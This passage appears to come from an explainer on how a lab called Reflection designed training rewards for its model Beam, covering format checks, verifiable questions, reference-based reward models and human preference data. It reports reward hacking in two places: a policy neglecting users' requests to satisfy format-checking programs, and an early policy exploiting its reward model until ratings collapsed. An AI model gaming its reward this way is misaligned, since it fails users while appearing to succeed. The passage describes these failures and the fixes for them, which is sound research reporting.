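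Reflection also needed two checks when training Beam to follow instructions about format and wording. A program can check whether an answer obeys a word limit, but when the reward depended only on such programs, the policy neglected the user's actual request. Reflection therefore also required a judge to confirm that the answer addressed that request.

Reflection also trained Beam on the questions described earlier, whose answers come from a database and which a program can check. Some of these questions require counting, ranking or adding up facts scattered across documents. A policy that misses one of the facts will usually get the answer wrong, so the reward penalises some omissions without a judge. This only works for questions with a definite answer, though, not for deciding what belongs in a summary.

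After training that included both kinds of task, Beam scored 67% on LongBench-v2, above the human experts' 50%. The report doesn't separate the effect of these rewards from the effect of the other training. LongBench-v2 uses multiple-choice questions, so it measures how well a model understands long documents, not how faithfully or fully it writes about them.

For open-ended conversation, Reflection still used a learned reward. A generative reward model compared each answer with a fixed reference answer on nine qualities, including correctness and coverage. Scoring answers individually worked less well because the scores used only about a quarter of the available range. In the first version, the policy's ratings peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model. Later versions used stronger judges and reference answers, and penalised length and habits such as unnecessary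 follow-up questions.

Reflection also collected new human judgements every two weeks on the latest policy's answers. In the early judgements, coverage affected people's overall preferences more than any other quality, but as the policy improved during training, staying focused mattered more. A reward model fitted only to the early judgements would have kept rewarding more content after people had begun to prefer less. At the end, Reflection's automatic judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.
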